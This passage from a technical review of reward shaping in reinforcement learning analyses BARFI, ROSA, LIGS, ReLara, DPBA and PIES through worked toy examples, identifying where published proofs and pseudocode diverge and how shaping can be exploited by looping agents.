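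The outer loop correctly lowers the weight. Retraining the agent at z = 0.9 confirms this, since p rises from 0.183 to 0.210. The same calculation at other weights gives:

| Weight z | θ after training | True return p | dJ/dz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.50 | 0.18 | −0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.25 |
| 0 | 1.50 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| −1 | 2.36 | 0.91 | −0.04 |

The outer loop inverts the advice instead of ignoring it, as it did with the one-step meta-gradient, but for a different reason. A negative weight made the agent learn faster in that case, but speed doesn't matter here because the agent has finished learning. The penalty keeps θ close to zero, so without shaping the agent picks A only 82% of the time. Setting z to −1 widens the gap between the two actions' rewards from 1 to 3, which partly overcomes the penalty.

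BARFI could get exactly the same policy by setting the shaping weight φ₃ to 0 and φ₂ to 3. A negative shaping weight is therefore weak evidence that the reverse of the advice was informative, because the weight may have helped only by making the differences between rewards larger. When both factors start at 1, the derivative is about 0.11 for φ₂ and −0.23 for φ₃, so the outer loop would change both, but it would change φ₃ faster.

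The derivative depends strongly on the size of the penalty. If the penalty is ten times smaller, the derivative at z = 1 shrinks to about −0.05, while at z = 0.5, where the agent's preference flips, it grows to −12.5. A weak penalty thus leaves long flat stretches with a steep drop between them. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) reports exploding outer gradients in a related problem, where one agent learns to steer another whose reward it cannot see. In sharp reward landscapes, a baseline that knew the second agent's reward got stuck in poor solutions.

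A strong penalty, by contrast, holds the agent back from the best policy. Zeng and colleagues compared a fixed bonus for randomness with one that fades during training, and found that the fixed bonus generally led to worse solutions to the original problem.

### Avoiding the matrix inverse

For a policy with 10,000 parameters, K has 100 million entries, and inverting a matrix takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of its width. BARFI never builds K or its inverse. It uses the Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series 1/(1 − x) = 1 + x + x² + …:

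K⁻¹ = η [ I + (I − ηK) + (I − ηK)² + … ]

The series converges if η is positive and small enough and every eigenvalue of K is positive. The penalty on the policy parameters helps make the eigenvalues positive.

The algorithm starts with the vector G, repeatedly multiplies it by (I − ηK), and adds up the results. Each multiplication needs only the product of K with a vector u. Standard software can compute this product by differentiating the dot product of Δ and u, a single number, with respect to θ. Such a Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. The total computation therefore grows in proportion to the number of parameters, whereas that of Hu and colleagues' incremental method grows with the cube of that number.

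Gupta and colleagues stop the series after six terms, which makes the result less accurate. The six terms give exactly the derivative of six gradient steps of size η, starting from the trained policy. In the two-action task with η = 1, the first term alone gives −0.04, six terms give −0.17 and 21 terms give −0.227, close to the full series' value of −0.23.

In the experiments, η was 0.0005 or 0.001. With η = 0.0005, six terms recover about a quarter of the inverse in a direction with stiffness 100, and about 0.3% of it in a direction with stiffness 1. The lost scale matters little, because the optimizers rescale each gradient. But if K is small in every direction compared with 1/η, all six terms are nearly the same, and the result points almost exactly along the one-step meta-gradient. So BARFI's outer loop may have been closer to a one-step method than its formula suggests, depending on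 how stiff the tasks were. It would still differ from BiPaRS in measuring the effect after more training on each blend.

*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal, 2026) presents a newer approach that needs no inverse. It uses the fact that, with a bonus of strength τ for randomness, the best policy picks each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/τ). This formula describes how the policy changes with its Q-values, so the outer loop only has to find how the Q-values change with φ. That change is a discounted sum of future quantities, which an algorithm can learn in the same way as an ordinary Q-value. For a single shaping weight shared by all states, it is the expected discounted shaping reward still to come.

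Their bound on the number of samples grows as ε⁻², compared with ε⁻³ for the best earlier method they list. The proof does not require the inner problem to have a single best solution. The gradient is exact only if the policy network can represent the formula, and the error grows with the mismatch between the two.

### How finished the policy is

BARFI's derivation assumes that the inner loop converges to a fixed point for every blend and discount rate. Gupta and colleagues say that suitable step sizes and penalties can generally ensure this. But without a penalty, the two-action task has a fixed point only when z is exactly 0.5. For any other z, θ drifts towards plus or minus infinity, and Δ approaches zero without reaching it. The best settings that Gupta and colleagues found for MountainCar had no penalty on the policy parameters.

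In practice the inner loop stops early. Training on the grid world begins with a warm-up, in which the agent collects 150 episodes and then makes 165 policy updates using the plain sum r + f. After that, each round has the same steps:

1. The agent runs its current policy for three new episodes, which the algorithm uses to estimate G.
2. The algorithm estimates K and B from stored episodes and updates the blend and the discount rate.
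3. The agent makes 15 policy updates on stored episodes, starting from its previous policy.

Each policy update in the last step uses a single episode. Starting from the previous policy makes sense if a small change in the blend moves the fixed point only slightly, which is another reason for the penalty. Gupta and colleagues also cite an earlier meta-learning result that bounds the error when the inner loop ends close to its fixed point, but the bound doesn't show that 15 noisy updates are enough to get that close.

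The warm-up gives the outer loop a partly trained policy to evaluate, but the agent first learns whatever behavior the unadjusted shaping rewards encourage. In the two-action task, an agent that completed its training on the plain sum would enter the outer loop picking the right action only 18% of the time.

In experiments by Gupta and colleagues, BARFI reached high true returns with several misleading shaping rewards. They write that their framework ensures that optimization won't lead to unintended behaviour, but the experiments don't guarantee this. Bahrpeyma places BARFI, like BiPaRS, among the methods that use the true return to revise shaping but have no theorem showing that they preserve the true optimum.

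BARFI also replaces some reward tuning with optimizer tuning. For the grid world, Gupta and colleagues list 14 settings for BARFI and 4 for REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm it builds on. Across all tasks, their experiments used the equivalent of about 15 years of computing time on a single processor thread.

### Using the reward to correct the learning algorithm

Gupta and colleagues also argue, more ambitiously, that the right learned reward can compensate for flaws in the learning algorithm, which may exist even if the designer's advice is sound.

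Their first example is discounting. The exact gradient of the discounted return multiplies the contribution of step t by γᵗ, so later steps count for less. Many algorithms drop this factor because they tend to need less data without it. But the resulting update is not the gradient of any objective, and it can lead to a worse policy.

Gupta and colleagues prove that some learned reward would make the flawed update equal to the exact one. Set γ̂ to 0 and let

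r̃(s,a) = Q(s,a) · d_γ(s,a) / d(s,a)

where Q is the true Q-value of the current policy, d is the expected number of times the agent takes action a in state s during an episode, and d_γ is the same count with each visit at step t multiplied by γᵗ. For example, if the agent only ever reaches a state at step 10 and γ is 0.9, the ratio is about 0.35. The missing factor has moved from the algorithm into the reward.

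In the second example, an algorithm reuses episodes from earlier policies. It should correct for differences in which states the current policy would visit and which actions it would choose, but these corrections can be very noisy, so many algorithms leave most of them out. A similar reward, with the old policy's visit count in the denominator, makes up for the missing corrections, provided that the old policy sometimes took every action the current one might take. This matters for BARFI because its inner loop trains on stored episodes.

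Both proofs show that a suitable reward exists, but not that the outer loop will find it. The formula contains the true Q-values of the current policy, and estimating those is much of the work of reinforcement learning. The formula also changes whenever the policy does. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function may be unable to represent the required values, or the algorithm may be unable to identify them.

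The simplified blends in the experiments could not represent this solution in general. In a state where r and f are zero for every action, every action earns the same φ₁(s), so with γ̂ at 0 the agent has no reason to prefer any of them. A reward that makes up for the algorithm's flaws in this way would have to depend on the action as well as the state.

### The argument against potentials

Gupta and colleagues developed BARFI partly because they thought potential-based shaping offered too little. A potential over states can change the noise in policy gradient estimates but not the expected gradient. The two-action task shows how large the effect on noise can be.

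Suppose the policy picks each action half the time. For one episode, the gradient estimate is (r − Φ) multiplied by 0.5 if the agent chose A and by −0.5 if it chose B, where Φ is the potential of the single state:

| Potential Φ | Estimate after A | Estimate after B | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.5625 |

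The mean never changes. A potential of 0.5, the average true return of this policy, removes the noise completely, while a potential of 3 multiplies the variance by 25. If ψ stands for ∇ log π(a|s), the change in variance for a one-step task with a single policy parameter is

Φ² E[ψ²] − 2Φ E[ψ² r]

This is always positive if Φ is positive and more than twice the largest reward. Gupta and colleagues suggest that it may often happen when a designer uses the optimal value function as the potential while the policy is still poor, because the potential then greatly overestimates the reward the agent will receive.

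The argument is correct for basic REINFORCE, but many policy-gradient methods already subtract an estimate of the state's average return from each sampled return. Potential-based shaping lowers both the sampled return and its average by Φ(s), so the potential cancels out and adds no noise once the estimate is accurate. Before then, a good potential can help, much as it does when it sets the starting Q-values in Q-learning.

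An outer loop can also be sensitive to a potential that has no effect on the agent's behaviour. Kusaka and colleagues studied a problem in which the outer loop changes the environment and has to infer the inner agent's reward from its actions. The agent acts the same whether or not its reward includes a potential, but the potential shifts the agent's values. The outer gradient depends on those values, so a wrong guess about the potential biases the gradient. They prove that when rewards are linear in known features, combining observations from sufficiently varied environments removes the bias. BARFI avoids this problem because it sets the inner reward itself.

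## A second player that decides where to add shaping

BiPaRS and BARFI both have to estimate how changing the reward would change the trained policy, and much of their difficulty comes from approximating this derivative. *Learning to Shape Rewards using a Game of Two Partners* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2023) avoids estimating this derivative by adding a second learner. In its method, ROSA (Reinforcement Learning Optimising Shaping Algorithm), one agent, the Controller, learns the task, and another, the Shaper, learns by trial and error where to add shaping rewards and how large to make them. The two learn at the same time and from the same experience, while BiPaRS alternates between its two loops.

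ROSA's Shaper also builds a shaping reward from scratch, whereas BiPaRS adjusts one supplied by a designer. ROSA as published therefore never has to evaluate a designer's shaping reward. It is relevant here because the Shaper can turn shaping on or off in each state, with a proof that this switching leaves the best policy unchanged.

### The game

ROSA is a Markov game, an extension of the Markov decision process in which several players each have their own reward. Only the Controller's actions move the environment from one state to the next. The Shaper can affect only the Controller's reward.

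When shaping is on, the Shaper picks a number b_t from a small set. Call this number its level. The shaping reward is the discounted change in level:

F_t = γb_{t+1} − b_t

This looks like potential-based shaping with the level in place of the potential Φ(s), except that a learning agent chooses the level during training. If I_t is 1 when shaping is on and 0 when it is off, the Controller maximises

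E[ Σ γᵗ ( r_t + I_t F_t ) ]

and the Shaper maximises

E[ Σ γᵗ ( r_t + I_t F_t − c_t + L(s_t) ) ]

The Shaper therefore receives the same reward as the Controller, including the shaping. It also incurs a penalty c_t, which is 1 on any step where it turns shaping on and 0 otherwise, and it receives a bonus L(s_t) when the Controller visits an unfamiliar state.

Each time step goes as follows:

1. Both agents observe the state.
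2. The Controller takes an action.
3. The Shaper decides whether to turn shaping on.
4. If shaping is off, the Controller receives the true reward r_t. If it is on, the Shaper picks its level and the Controller receives r_t + F_t.
5. The environment moves to the next state.

The Shaper chooses only where an active stretch begins. Once shaping is on, it ends at each following step with a fixed probability.

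Mguni and colleagues tried two novelty bonuses. The simpler one is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of earlier visits to the state. The other uses two neural networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained to copy the first network's output. The second network copies poorly in states that the agent has rarely seen, so the size of its error measures novelty. Many exploration methods give such a bonus to the agent that does the task, and that agent can then seek novelty and neglect the goal. In ROSA, the Controller never receives the bonus, and the bonus can only influence which states the Shaper promotes.

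All three policies learn by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how much each update can change the policy. One policy controls the task, a second operates the switch and a third sets the level.

### What a switch costs

The cost makes the Shaper selective. Without it, the Shaper could turn shaping on everywhere and would have to learn a good level for every state. Mguni and colleagues argue that the switch makes the Shaper's problem much smaller than the Controller's, so the Shaper learns quickly enough to guide the Controller while it trains. In a small task, the difference in size is modest. On a grid of 625 cells with four moves, the Controller has 2,500 state-action pairs to evaluate, and the switch has 1,250. The Shaper's choices are also harder to evaluate, because their effect depends on how the Controller learns.

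The equations fix the switching cost at 1, but it is adjustable in the experiments. On a 25-by-25 grid, final performance was good only when the cost was roughly between 0.01 and 0.1 (−0.1 to −0.01 when written as a reward). If the cost is too low, the Shaper adds shaping almost indiscriminately, and if it is too high, the Shaper withholds shaping that would have helped. Mguni and colleagues say that users must tune the cost for each environment, and they leave how to set it to future work.

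This weakens the case for ROSA as a way to avoid hand-tuning. The designer no longer has to choose the size of each shaping reward, but has to find a workable cost within a tenfold range. The only way to check a candidate cost is to train an agent with it.

### Why the shaping should cancel

Suppose that shaping turns on at step m and off at step n. The discounted shaping over that stretch is

γᵐ(γb_{m+1} − b_m) + … + γⁿ⁻¹(γb_n − b_{n−1}) = γⁿb_n − γᵐb_m

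The levels in between cancel, as potentials do. Mguni and colleagues require the level to be zero at every switching time, so b_m and b_n are both 0 and the shaping rewards over the stretch sum to zero. This holds for every stretch on every path, whatever the Shaper does. Each Controller policy therefore has the same return with or without the Shaper, and the best policy does not change.

For example, take γ = 0.95 and let shaping turn on at step 5 and off at step 8, with a level of 1 in between:

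| Step | Level now | Level at next step | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | −0.05 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Discounted back to step 5, the total is 0.95 − 0.0475 − 0.9025 = 0. The Controller receives 0.95 at once, loses a little of it while the shaping is on, and loses the rest when the shaping switches off.

This result holds even if the levels change as the Shaper learns, because the cancellation requires only that the level the Controller gains on one step equals the level it gives up on the next. Bahrpeyma notes that a 2012 theorem had already extended policy invariance to potentials that vary over time.

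The proof does depend on when the last shaping reward, which cancels the earlier ones, arrives. In their equations, Mguni and colleagues write the shaping reward as b_t − b_{t−1}/γ, which has the same discounted value as the form above but arrives one step later. The last reward then falls on the step where the switch goes off, when the printed objective includes no shaping. The proof counts that reward anyway. Using the form γb_{t+1} − b_t, as their algorithm does, removes this discrepancy.

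Under the zero condition, if shaping turns on at one step and off at the next, both levels are zero and the Controller receives no shaping reward. The experiments used ending probabilities between 0.5 and 0.95, so at least half of all active stretches would last a single step and, under the condition in the proof, contain no shaping.

### The algorithm as printed

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix omits the zero condition, since it never sets the level to zero when a stretch begins or ends. At each step it samples the switch. If the switch is on, it samples a level for the current state and one for the next state, then gives a shaping reward of γb_{t+1} − b_t. If the switch is off, it gives no shaping reward.

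This omission can change the best policy. Suppose that an agent stands at a fork. A goal worth 0.5 is two steps to the left and a goal worth 1 is two steps to the right. The Shaper turns shaping on at the fork and leaves it off elsewhere, and its level is 0 at the fork, 1 in the next cell to the left and 0 in the next cell to the right. Stepping left then earns 0.95 × 1 − 0 = 0.95. On the following step the switch is off, so the Controller never repays the loan. With a discount rate of 0.99 for the Controller, as in the experiments, the two routes compare as follows:

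| Route | Shaping | Discounted true reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, to the goal worth 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.495 | 1.445 |
| Right, to the goal worth 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The worse goal gives the higher total, but the agent could do better still by never reaching either goal. If it keeps stepping left and returning to the fork, it collects 0.95 on every second move, for a discounted total of about 48.

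The cause is the same as in the corridor, where an agent looped because BiPaRS had learned unequal weights for stepping on and off the halfway cell. The printed algorithm multiplies a potential-like reward by a weight of 0 or 1 that depends on the state, so the Controller can collect a gain in a state with weight 1 and avoid the matching loss in a state with weight 0. Sampling a new level each time is a less serious problem. If the weight were always 1, the average level in each state would act as an ordinary potential, and the sampling would only add noise.

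The Shaper's objective makes the problem worse because it includes the shaping rewards that the Controller receives. Unless those rewards add up to zero, the Shaper increases its own return by handing them out. With a switching cost of 0.1, each bonus of 0.95 that isn't offset by other shaping rewards would add 0.85 to the Shaper's return, whether or not it helped the Controller with the task.

This analysis is of the algorithm as printed, and the code behind the experiments may differ. Mguni and colleagues state the zero condition in their main text and say it is easy to ensure. In one of their mazes, which had goals worth 0.5 and 1, the Controller did learn to favour the better goal. The version in the AAAI conference proceedings doesn't settle whether the code differs, because it states the same condition but prints no pseudocode, and its reference to the appendix with the full code reads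 "Sec. ??".

A small change would make the algorithm match the proof. It could pay

γI_{t+1}b_{t+1} − I_t b_t

on every step, including steps where the switch is off. The level would then count as zero whenever shaping is off, and the Controller would repay each loan as it left the active region. The algorithm would also have to store each sampled level and reuse it on the next step, and count the level as zero when an episode ends, since otherwise an agent could reach a goal with a loan still open.

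Even that would not make the guarantee exact with the reported settings, because the shaping formula uses γ = 0.95 while the agents discount their rewards at 0.99. A Controller that gains 0.95 and loses 1 on the next step ends up with 0.95 − 0.99 = −0.04. Holding a level of 1 through a ten-step stretch leaves it with about −0.35. These losses are small compared with a goal worth 1, but they grow with the length of the stretch.

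The experiments also standardise the rewards and clip them to between −1 and 1. If the level rises from 0 to 1, 2 and 3 and then drops back to 0, the shaping rewards are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and −3, which sum to zero when discounted at a rate of 0.95. Clipping alone would turn the −3 into −1 and leave the Controller with a discounted total of about 1.7. Bahrpeyma lists reward normalisation among the areas where implementations often diverge from theoretical guarantees.

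### How much "no worse" promises

Mguni and colleagues also claim that the Shaper never lowers the Controller's final true return. Formally, for some finite N, the Controller's policy after N or more updates earns at least as much true reward with the Shaper as without it.

The theorem puts no limit on N, so it would still hold if an agent learned more slowly with the Shaper for a million updates and caught up afterwards. A designer adds shaping to save training time, so a guarantee that may begin only after training has ended is of little practical use.

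The proof also doesn't establish the claim for a finite N. Its first step is that the Controller is no worse off once both agents have converged, and its second is meant to extend this result to some earlier update. But one run can stay behind another even if both approach the same final return. For example, if the true return after m updates is 1 − 0.5ᵐ without the Shaper and 1 − 0.9ᵐ with it, both approach 1, but the run with the Shaper is worse after every update. The error is to choose an N that brings the returns within one small margin of their limits, and then use the same N for every margin, however small.

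The claim does hold if both runs reach an optimal policy after finitely many updates. In that case the theorem shows only that the two policies are equally good, because the best policy is the same with and without the Shaper. The run with the Shaper could end up better only if the other run got stuck before reaching the optimum. This is a common problem with sparse rewards, but the theorem does not cover it.

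The convergence proof is for a form of Q-learning, whereas the experiments used PPO and neural networks. The proof reduces the game to a single decision problem and assumes that Q-values are weighted sums of fixed features. The error is then at most 1/√(1 − γ²) times the smallest error those features allow, or about seven times when the discount rate γ is 0.99.

### Why the Shaper would switch at all

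If the shaping always cancels, the Shaper does best by never switching once novelty has worn off and the Controller has learned the best policy. In the proof, the Shaper's value without novelty is the Controller's true return minus the cost of switching, and a Controller that has learned the best policy earns the same true return however often the Shaper switches. The proof's conclusion that the Shaper's best policy maximises the true return relies on treating the switching cost as a constant, even though the Shaper chooses how often to switch.

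The paper's own rule for the switch leads to the same result. Under it, the Shaper turns shaping on in a state if doing so is worth at least as much as leaving it off. At the equilibrium, the only effect of turning it on is to subtract 1 from the Shaper's reward.

The novelty bonus does not change this by itself. Shaping that cancels doesn't change the behavior of a Controller that already responds optimally to its reward, so the Shaper can't use it to send the Controller to unfamiliar states. Any benefit has to come earlier, while the Controller's value estimates are still wrong and a temporary gain can attract it somewhere useful, which is also how ordinary potentials help. During that period, the novelty bonus could give the Shaper an incentive to add shaping.

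However, it is unclear how the Shaper could learn which temporary gains are useful. PPO collects a batch of steps with the Controller's policy held fixed, then updates both agents. Within that batch, the Controller picks its actions from the state alone, so turning shaping on cannot affect what it does until after the next update. The Shaper's choices therefore change only the expected shaping rewards and switching cost in the batch, not the expected true rewards or novelty bonuses. If the shaping rewards cancel out, the Shaper's expected gradient trains it only to avoid the switching cost.

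BiPaRS avoids this gap because its meta-gradient measures how the shaping weights affect the true return after a policy update. ROSA saves computation by skipping that derivative, but the update printed in its paper includes nothing to replace it.

The reported experiments nevertheless favoured ROSA. Even without the novelty bonus, it learned better than plain PPO on the 25-by-25 grid, although the version with the neural-network bonus did better still. The equilibrium theory can't explain a benefit without the bonus. Perhaps the shaping did not cancel in practice, which would have given the Shaper something to learn from. But the Shaper would then have learned which states produce large shaping rewards, and those need not be the states where shaping helps. Comparing the printed algorithm with a version that enforces the zero condition exactly could test this explanation.

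### Switching a designer's reward on and off

A designer who already has a shaping reward f might use the Shaper only to switch f on where it helps and off where it misleads. This would amount to learning shaping weights restricted to 0 and 1. But the invariance proof would no longer apply, because it relies on the Shaper being able to set the levels to zero at both ends of a stretch. With a fixed f, the rewards added over a stretch need not cancel out.

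In the two-action task, turning the switch on makes B the best action for the Controller, and nothing later cancels the misleading reward of 2. The final policy is therefore correct only if the Shaper learns to leave the switch off.

With ROSA's objective, the Shaper would learn the opposite. Suppose that switching costs 0.1 and the Controller always learns the best response:

| Switch | Controller picks | True return | Shaper's return as in ROSA | Shaper's return on true reward alone |
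|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| On | B | 0 | 1.9 | −0.1 |

ROSA counts shaping as part of the Shaper's return, so it would favour leaving the bad advice on. Adapting the method to a designer's reward therefore requires removing the shaping from the Shaper's objective and judging the Shaper on the true reward. The result would be a version of the outer loop in BiPaRS that uses trial and error instead of a derivative. It would offer the same indirect protection against bad advice that a reviewer of Hu and colleagues' paper found insufficient.

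A potential-based reward can lose its guarantee if the switch acts on the reward itself. In the corridor, turning shaping off only on the halfway cell would remove the penalty for leaving it and bring back the loop that unequal weights can cause in BiPaRS. Switching the potential on and off instead keeps the guarantee, but the designer must be able to express the advice as a potential.

### Teams, and a reward agent without a switch

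*LIGS* (Mguni, Jafferjee and colleagues, 2021) applied the same idea to teams of agents that share a reward. The second player, called the Generator, observes the state and the whole team's actions, and gives every member the same shaping reward. Its novelty bonus depends on the state and the team's joint action, so it can favour combinations of actions that the team has not tried, which matters in tasks where no agent can succeed alone. In one test, two agents had to gather around an apple and pick it up at the same time, and an agent that tried alone was penalised. The Generator learned to turn shaping on near the apple only when both agents were within two cells of it.

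LIGS has the same gap between proof and pseudocode as ROSA. Mguni and colleagues acknowledge that putting a learner's actions into the shaping reward may break the classical invariance result. They restore it in the text by setting the level to zero at switching times, but the printed algorithm has no step that does so. They also report using 1 as the only possible level. Under the proof, this still allows a bonus of 0.95 with a later deduction that offsets it. Under the printed formula, every active step adds 0.95 − 1 = −0.05, so the Generator could only impose a small, constant penalty where it switches on.

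In the experiments, performance depended on where the switch turned shaping on. In a task where two agents had to take turns passing through a narrow corridor, the learned switch did better than shaping in every state, while a switch that turned on at random did worse than no shaping at all. The invariance theorem holds for every switching policy, including a random one, so it does not guarantee faster learning. LIGS also won more often than the rival methods on five battle scenarios from the video game StarCraft II, with three training runs per method.

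Ma, Sima and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with An Assistant Reward Agent*, keep the second player but drop both the switch and the cancelling formula. Their system, ReLara, has a reward agent that observes the state and the policy agent's action and suggests a reward. The policy agent trains on

r + βr_s

where r_s is the suggestion and β is a fixed weight, 0.2 by default. The reward agent trains on the true reward alone, so unlike the Shaper it gains nothing directly from generous suggestions.

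Ma and colleagues also treat the policy agent's parameters as a hidden part of the reward agent's environment. Their model can therefore represent how a suggestion changes those parameters and, through them, later actions, an effect missing from ROSA's update. In practice, the algorithm captures this effect only loosely. When the policy agent trains on a stored step, the algorithm generates a new suggestion from the reward agent instead of using the stored one, so the reward agent may get credit for a suggestion that never entered an update.

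ReLara has no invariance theorem. Ma and colleagues write that its policies stay consistent with the original task because the reward agent has no other objective, but this argument concerns what the reward agent should learn, not every reward it might suggest. They also say that no formal proof of convergence is available yet. The fixed weight limits the effect of a bad suggestion on any single step, but these effects can add up over an episode. If suggestions can be as high as 1, a weight of 0.2 allows at most 0.2 per step, too little to reverse the choice between A and B in the two-action task. But an agent that collected 0.2 on every step forever would earn a discounted total of 20 at a discount rate of 0.99, far more than a single goal reward of 1.

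Ma and colleagues tested ReLara on ten tasks with sparse rewards, mostly simulated robots. Averaged over training, ReLara's return was higher than ROSA's on all ten. ROSA's return was below that of plain PPO on six of the tasks and above it on three. When a robot arm had to touch a target, PPO averaged 110 and ROSA 0.27. These averages include the early part of training, so they don't contradict a theorem about what happens eventually, but they show that adding a Shaper can make learning much worse in practice. However, Ma and colleagues developed ReLara, a rival method, and ROSA's results depend heavily on tuning the switching cost. They also describe ROSA as a zero-sum game in which the agents compete, although Mguni and colleagues designed the agents to cooperate and call the game nonzero-sum.

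ReLara also has a sensitive setting, β. When a robot arm had to push a cube to a target, the average return was 0.3 with β at 0.1, 58.7 at 0.2, 5.6 at 0.3 and 0.4 at 0.4. Performance varied less on several other tasks, and Ma and colleagues describe it as generally robust to changes in β. They also tried using the reward agent for only half of the training. On every task, the average return was highest when they used it throughout, and lowest when they used it only in the second half.

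## Limiting bad advice without a weight for each state

BiPaRS and BARFI add a designer's advice to the reward and must estimate from noisy experience how much of it to keep. Two other approaches avoid learning a weight for each state. PIES (policy invariant explicit shaping) uses the advice only to influence the agent's choice of actions, without adding it to the reward, and fades it out on a schedule. HEPO (Heuristic-Enhanced Policy Optimization) leaves the advice in the reward but requires the policy to earn at least as much true reward as a policy trained on the advice alone.

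### A potential that learns the advice

PIES grew out of a failed attempt to make arbitrary advice safe by turning it into a potential. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) shows why potentials are awkward for advice about actions, using a small example that ignores discounting. Suppose a designer tries to encourage action a in state s by giving that state-action pair a potential of 1 and every other pair a potential of 0. An agent that takes the action then receives a shaping reward of Φ(s',a') − Φ(s,a) = 0 − 1 = −1, which discourages the action. To fix this, the designer would have to set potentials for whatever can follow the action, which requires knowing how the environment responds.

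Their method, dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), learns the potential instead. The agent keeps a second set of Q-values, Φ(s,a), which it trains on the negative of the designer's shaping reward f. Once these have converged, they satisfy, on average,

Φ(s,a) = −f(s,a) + γΦ(s',a')

and rearranging gives

γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a) = f(s,a)

The left side is potential-based shaping, and the right side is the reward the designer wrote. The designer therefore seems to get both the intended reward and the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

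The agent has to add the potential back before choosing an action, as with any potential over actions. But Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that it only has to add back the initial potential, Φ₀, so it could skip this step if every potential starts at zero.

But an agent that skips the step and receives f on average trains on the plain sum r + f. In the two-action task, the true reward favours A and the designer's bonus of 2 favours B. Φ(B) converges to −2, so the shaping reward for B is 0 − (−2) = 2. The agent then values A at 1 and B at 2, and picks B.

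*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* identified the error in 2020. If an agent takes an action at time t, the shaping rewards from then on sum to −Φₜ(s,a), the negative of the action's potential at that moment. The original proof started its sum at time 0 and so arrived at −Φ₀(s,a), which is correct only for the first action of training. This error would be harmless if the potential depended only on the state, but because it also depends on the action, the agent has to add back the current potential. In the two-action task, doing so gives the correct values, 1 + 0 = 1 for A and 2 − 2 = 0 for B.

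Harutyunyan and colleagues had tested DPBA only with helpful advice. In one test, the agent had to cross a 20-by-20 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, and the advice was a reward of 1 for every move right or down. Agents that received this reward as a plain bonus found a cycle of moves that kept earning it and got worse with training, while DPBA agents learned faster than agents with no advice.

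That may be due to a delay in learning the potential rather than to invariance. Suppose an agent keeps pushing right against the edge of the grid. With the experiment's settings (γ = 0.99, and a learning rate of 0.1 for Φ), its first push earns a shaping reward of −0.099, because the potential has only begun to fall. The shaping reward stays negative until about the 96th push, and by then the agent has probably gone elsewhere. If it kept pushing, the shaping reward would rise towards the full 1 per push.

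The 2020 paper tested the opposite kind of advice on a 2-by-2 grid, giving the agent a reward of 1 for every move away from the goal. Agents that added back the current potential settled on the best policy, but DPBA agents never did, even with much more random exploration.

### Why the correction removed the benefit

The corrected version then failed with good advice. On the same small grid, agents that received a bonus for moving towards the goal learned more slowly than agents without advice.

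The cause is a mismatch in timing. The agent received its early shaping rewards when the potential was near zero, so they were small. By the time the agent adds the potential back, good advice has pushed it further below zero. The correction therefore subtracts more than the shaping added, precisely for the actions the designer recommended.

The two-action task shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the bonus of 2 is on the better action, A, instead. All values start at zero, and each update closes a tenth of the gap to its target. When the agent first tries A, it earns the true reward of 1 and a shaping reward of 0, so its Q-value for A rises to 0.1. But the potential of A falls to −0.2. The agent's score for A is now −0.1, below its score of 0 for B, so it prefers B, the worse action.

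An agent with no advice would prefer A after one try. The advised agent's score for A does not rise above zero until the 13th try. Until then it prefers B, so it has to make most of those tries through random exploration.

A cleverer correction would gain little. Removing the potential exactly stops the advice from affecting the agent's choices, and any error in the removal pushes those choices in the wrong direction.

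### Keeping the advice out of the reward

PIES keeps the second set of values but never converts them into a reward. The agent learns Q(s,a) from the true reward alone. Alongside it, the agent learns Ψ(s,a), an estimate of how much advice reward it would collect after taking action a. (The original paper learns the negative of this quantity and subtracts it, which comes to the same thing.) When the agent acts greedily, it picks the action with the highest

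Q(s,a) + ξΨ(s,a)

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. The constant C is the number of episodes over which the advice fades.

In the two-action task with the bad advice on B, an agent with accurate values scores A at 1 and B at 2ξ. It picks B while ξ is above 0.5, which lasts for the first three episodes if C is 5 and the first 25 if C is 50. It then switches to A immediately because its Q-values never included the advice. An agent that learned from r + f until the designer abruptly removed f would still value B at 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would need to try B seven more times before it preferred A.

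The case for PIES is strongest when the advice is bad. PIES only has to reduce ξ to zero over time, whereas BiPaRS depends on its outer loop finding the right weights. Once ξ reaches zero, the agent is an ordinary learner with unusual starting values. However bad the advice was, the agent will then find the best policy if an ordinary learner would from the same starting values.

The separation is less complete in longer tasks. The experiments used Sarsa, which resembles Q-learning but updates each value towards that of the action the agent actually takes next. While bad advice steers the agent, its Q-values therefore reflect the true return of acting on that advice, and the agent has to correct them after the advice fades. If it has stopped exploring by then, it may not be able to. In the corridor with the oversized bonus, a PIES agent could still shuttle back and forth early in training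 and learn little about the goal during that time.

In experiments, PIES reached the best policy on the 2-by-2 grid despite the bad advice. With good advice, it learned faster than plain Sarsa on the 20-by-20 grid and at balancing a pole on a cart. The gain on the 2-by-2 grid was small.

However, the researchers chose C knowing whether the advice was good. On the small grid, they used 5 for the bad advice and 50 for the good. The two larger tasks had only good advice, with C at 100 and 200. A designer who doesn't know the quality of the advice can't choose C this way. A slow fade prolongs the harm from bad advice, and a fast one removes good advice before the agent has used it. Bahrpeyma lists the relation between how fast shaping changes and how stable the learner is as an unresolved problem for the field.

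### Letting returns end the advice

Satsangi and Behboudian (2023), two of the PIES researchers, replaced the time-based schedule with a test in *Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning*. The agent chooses whether to follow Q or Ψ at the start of each episode and records the true return. This is a two-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs.

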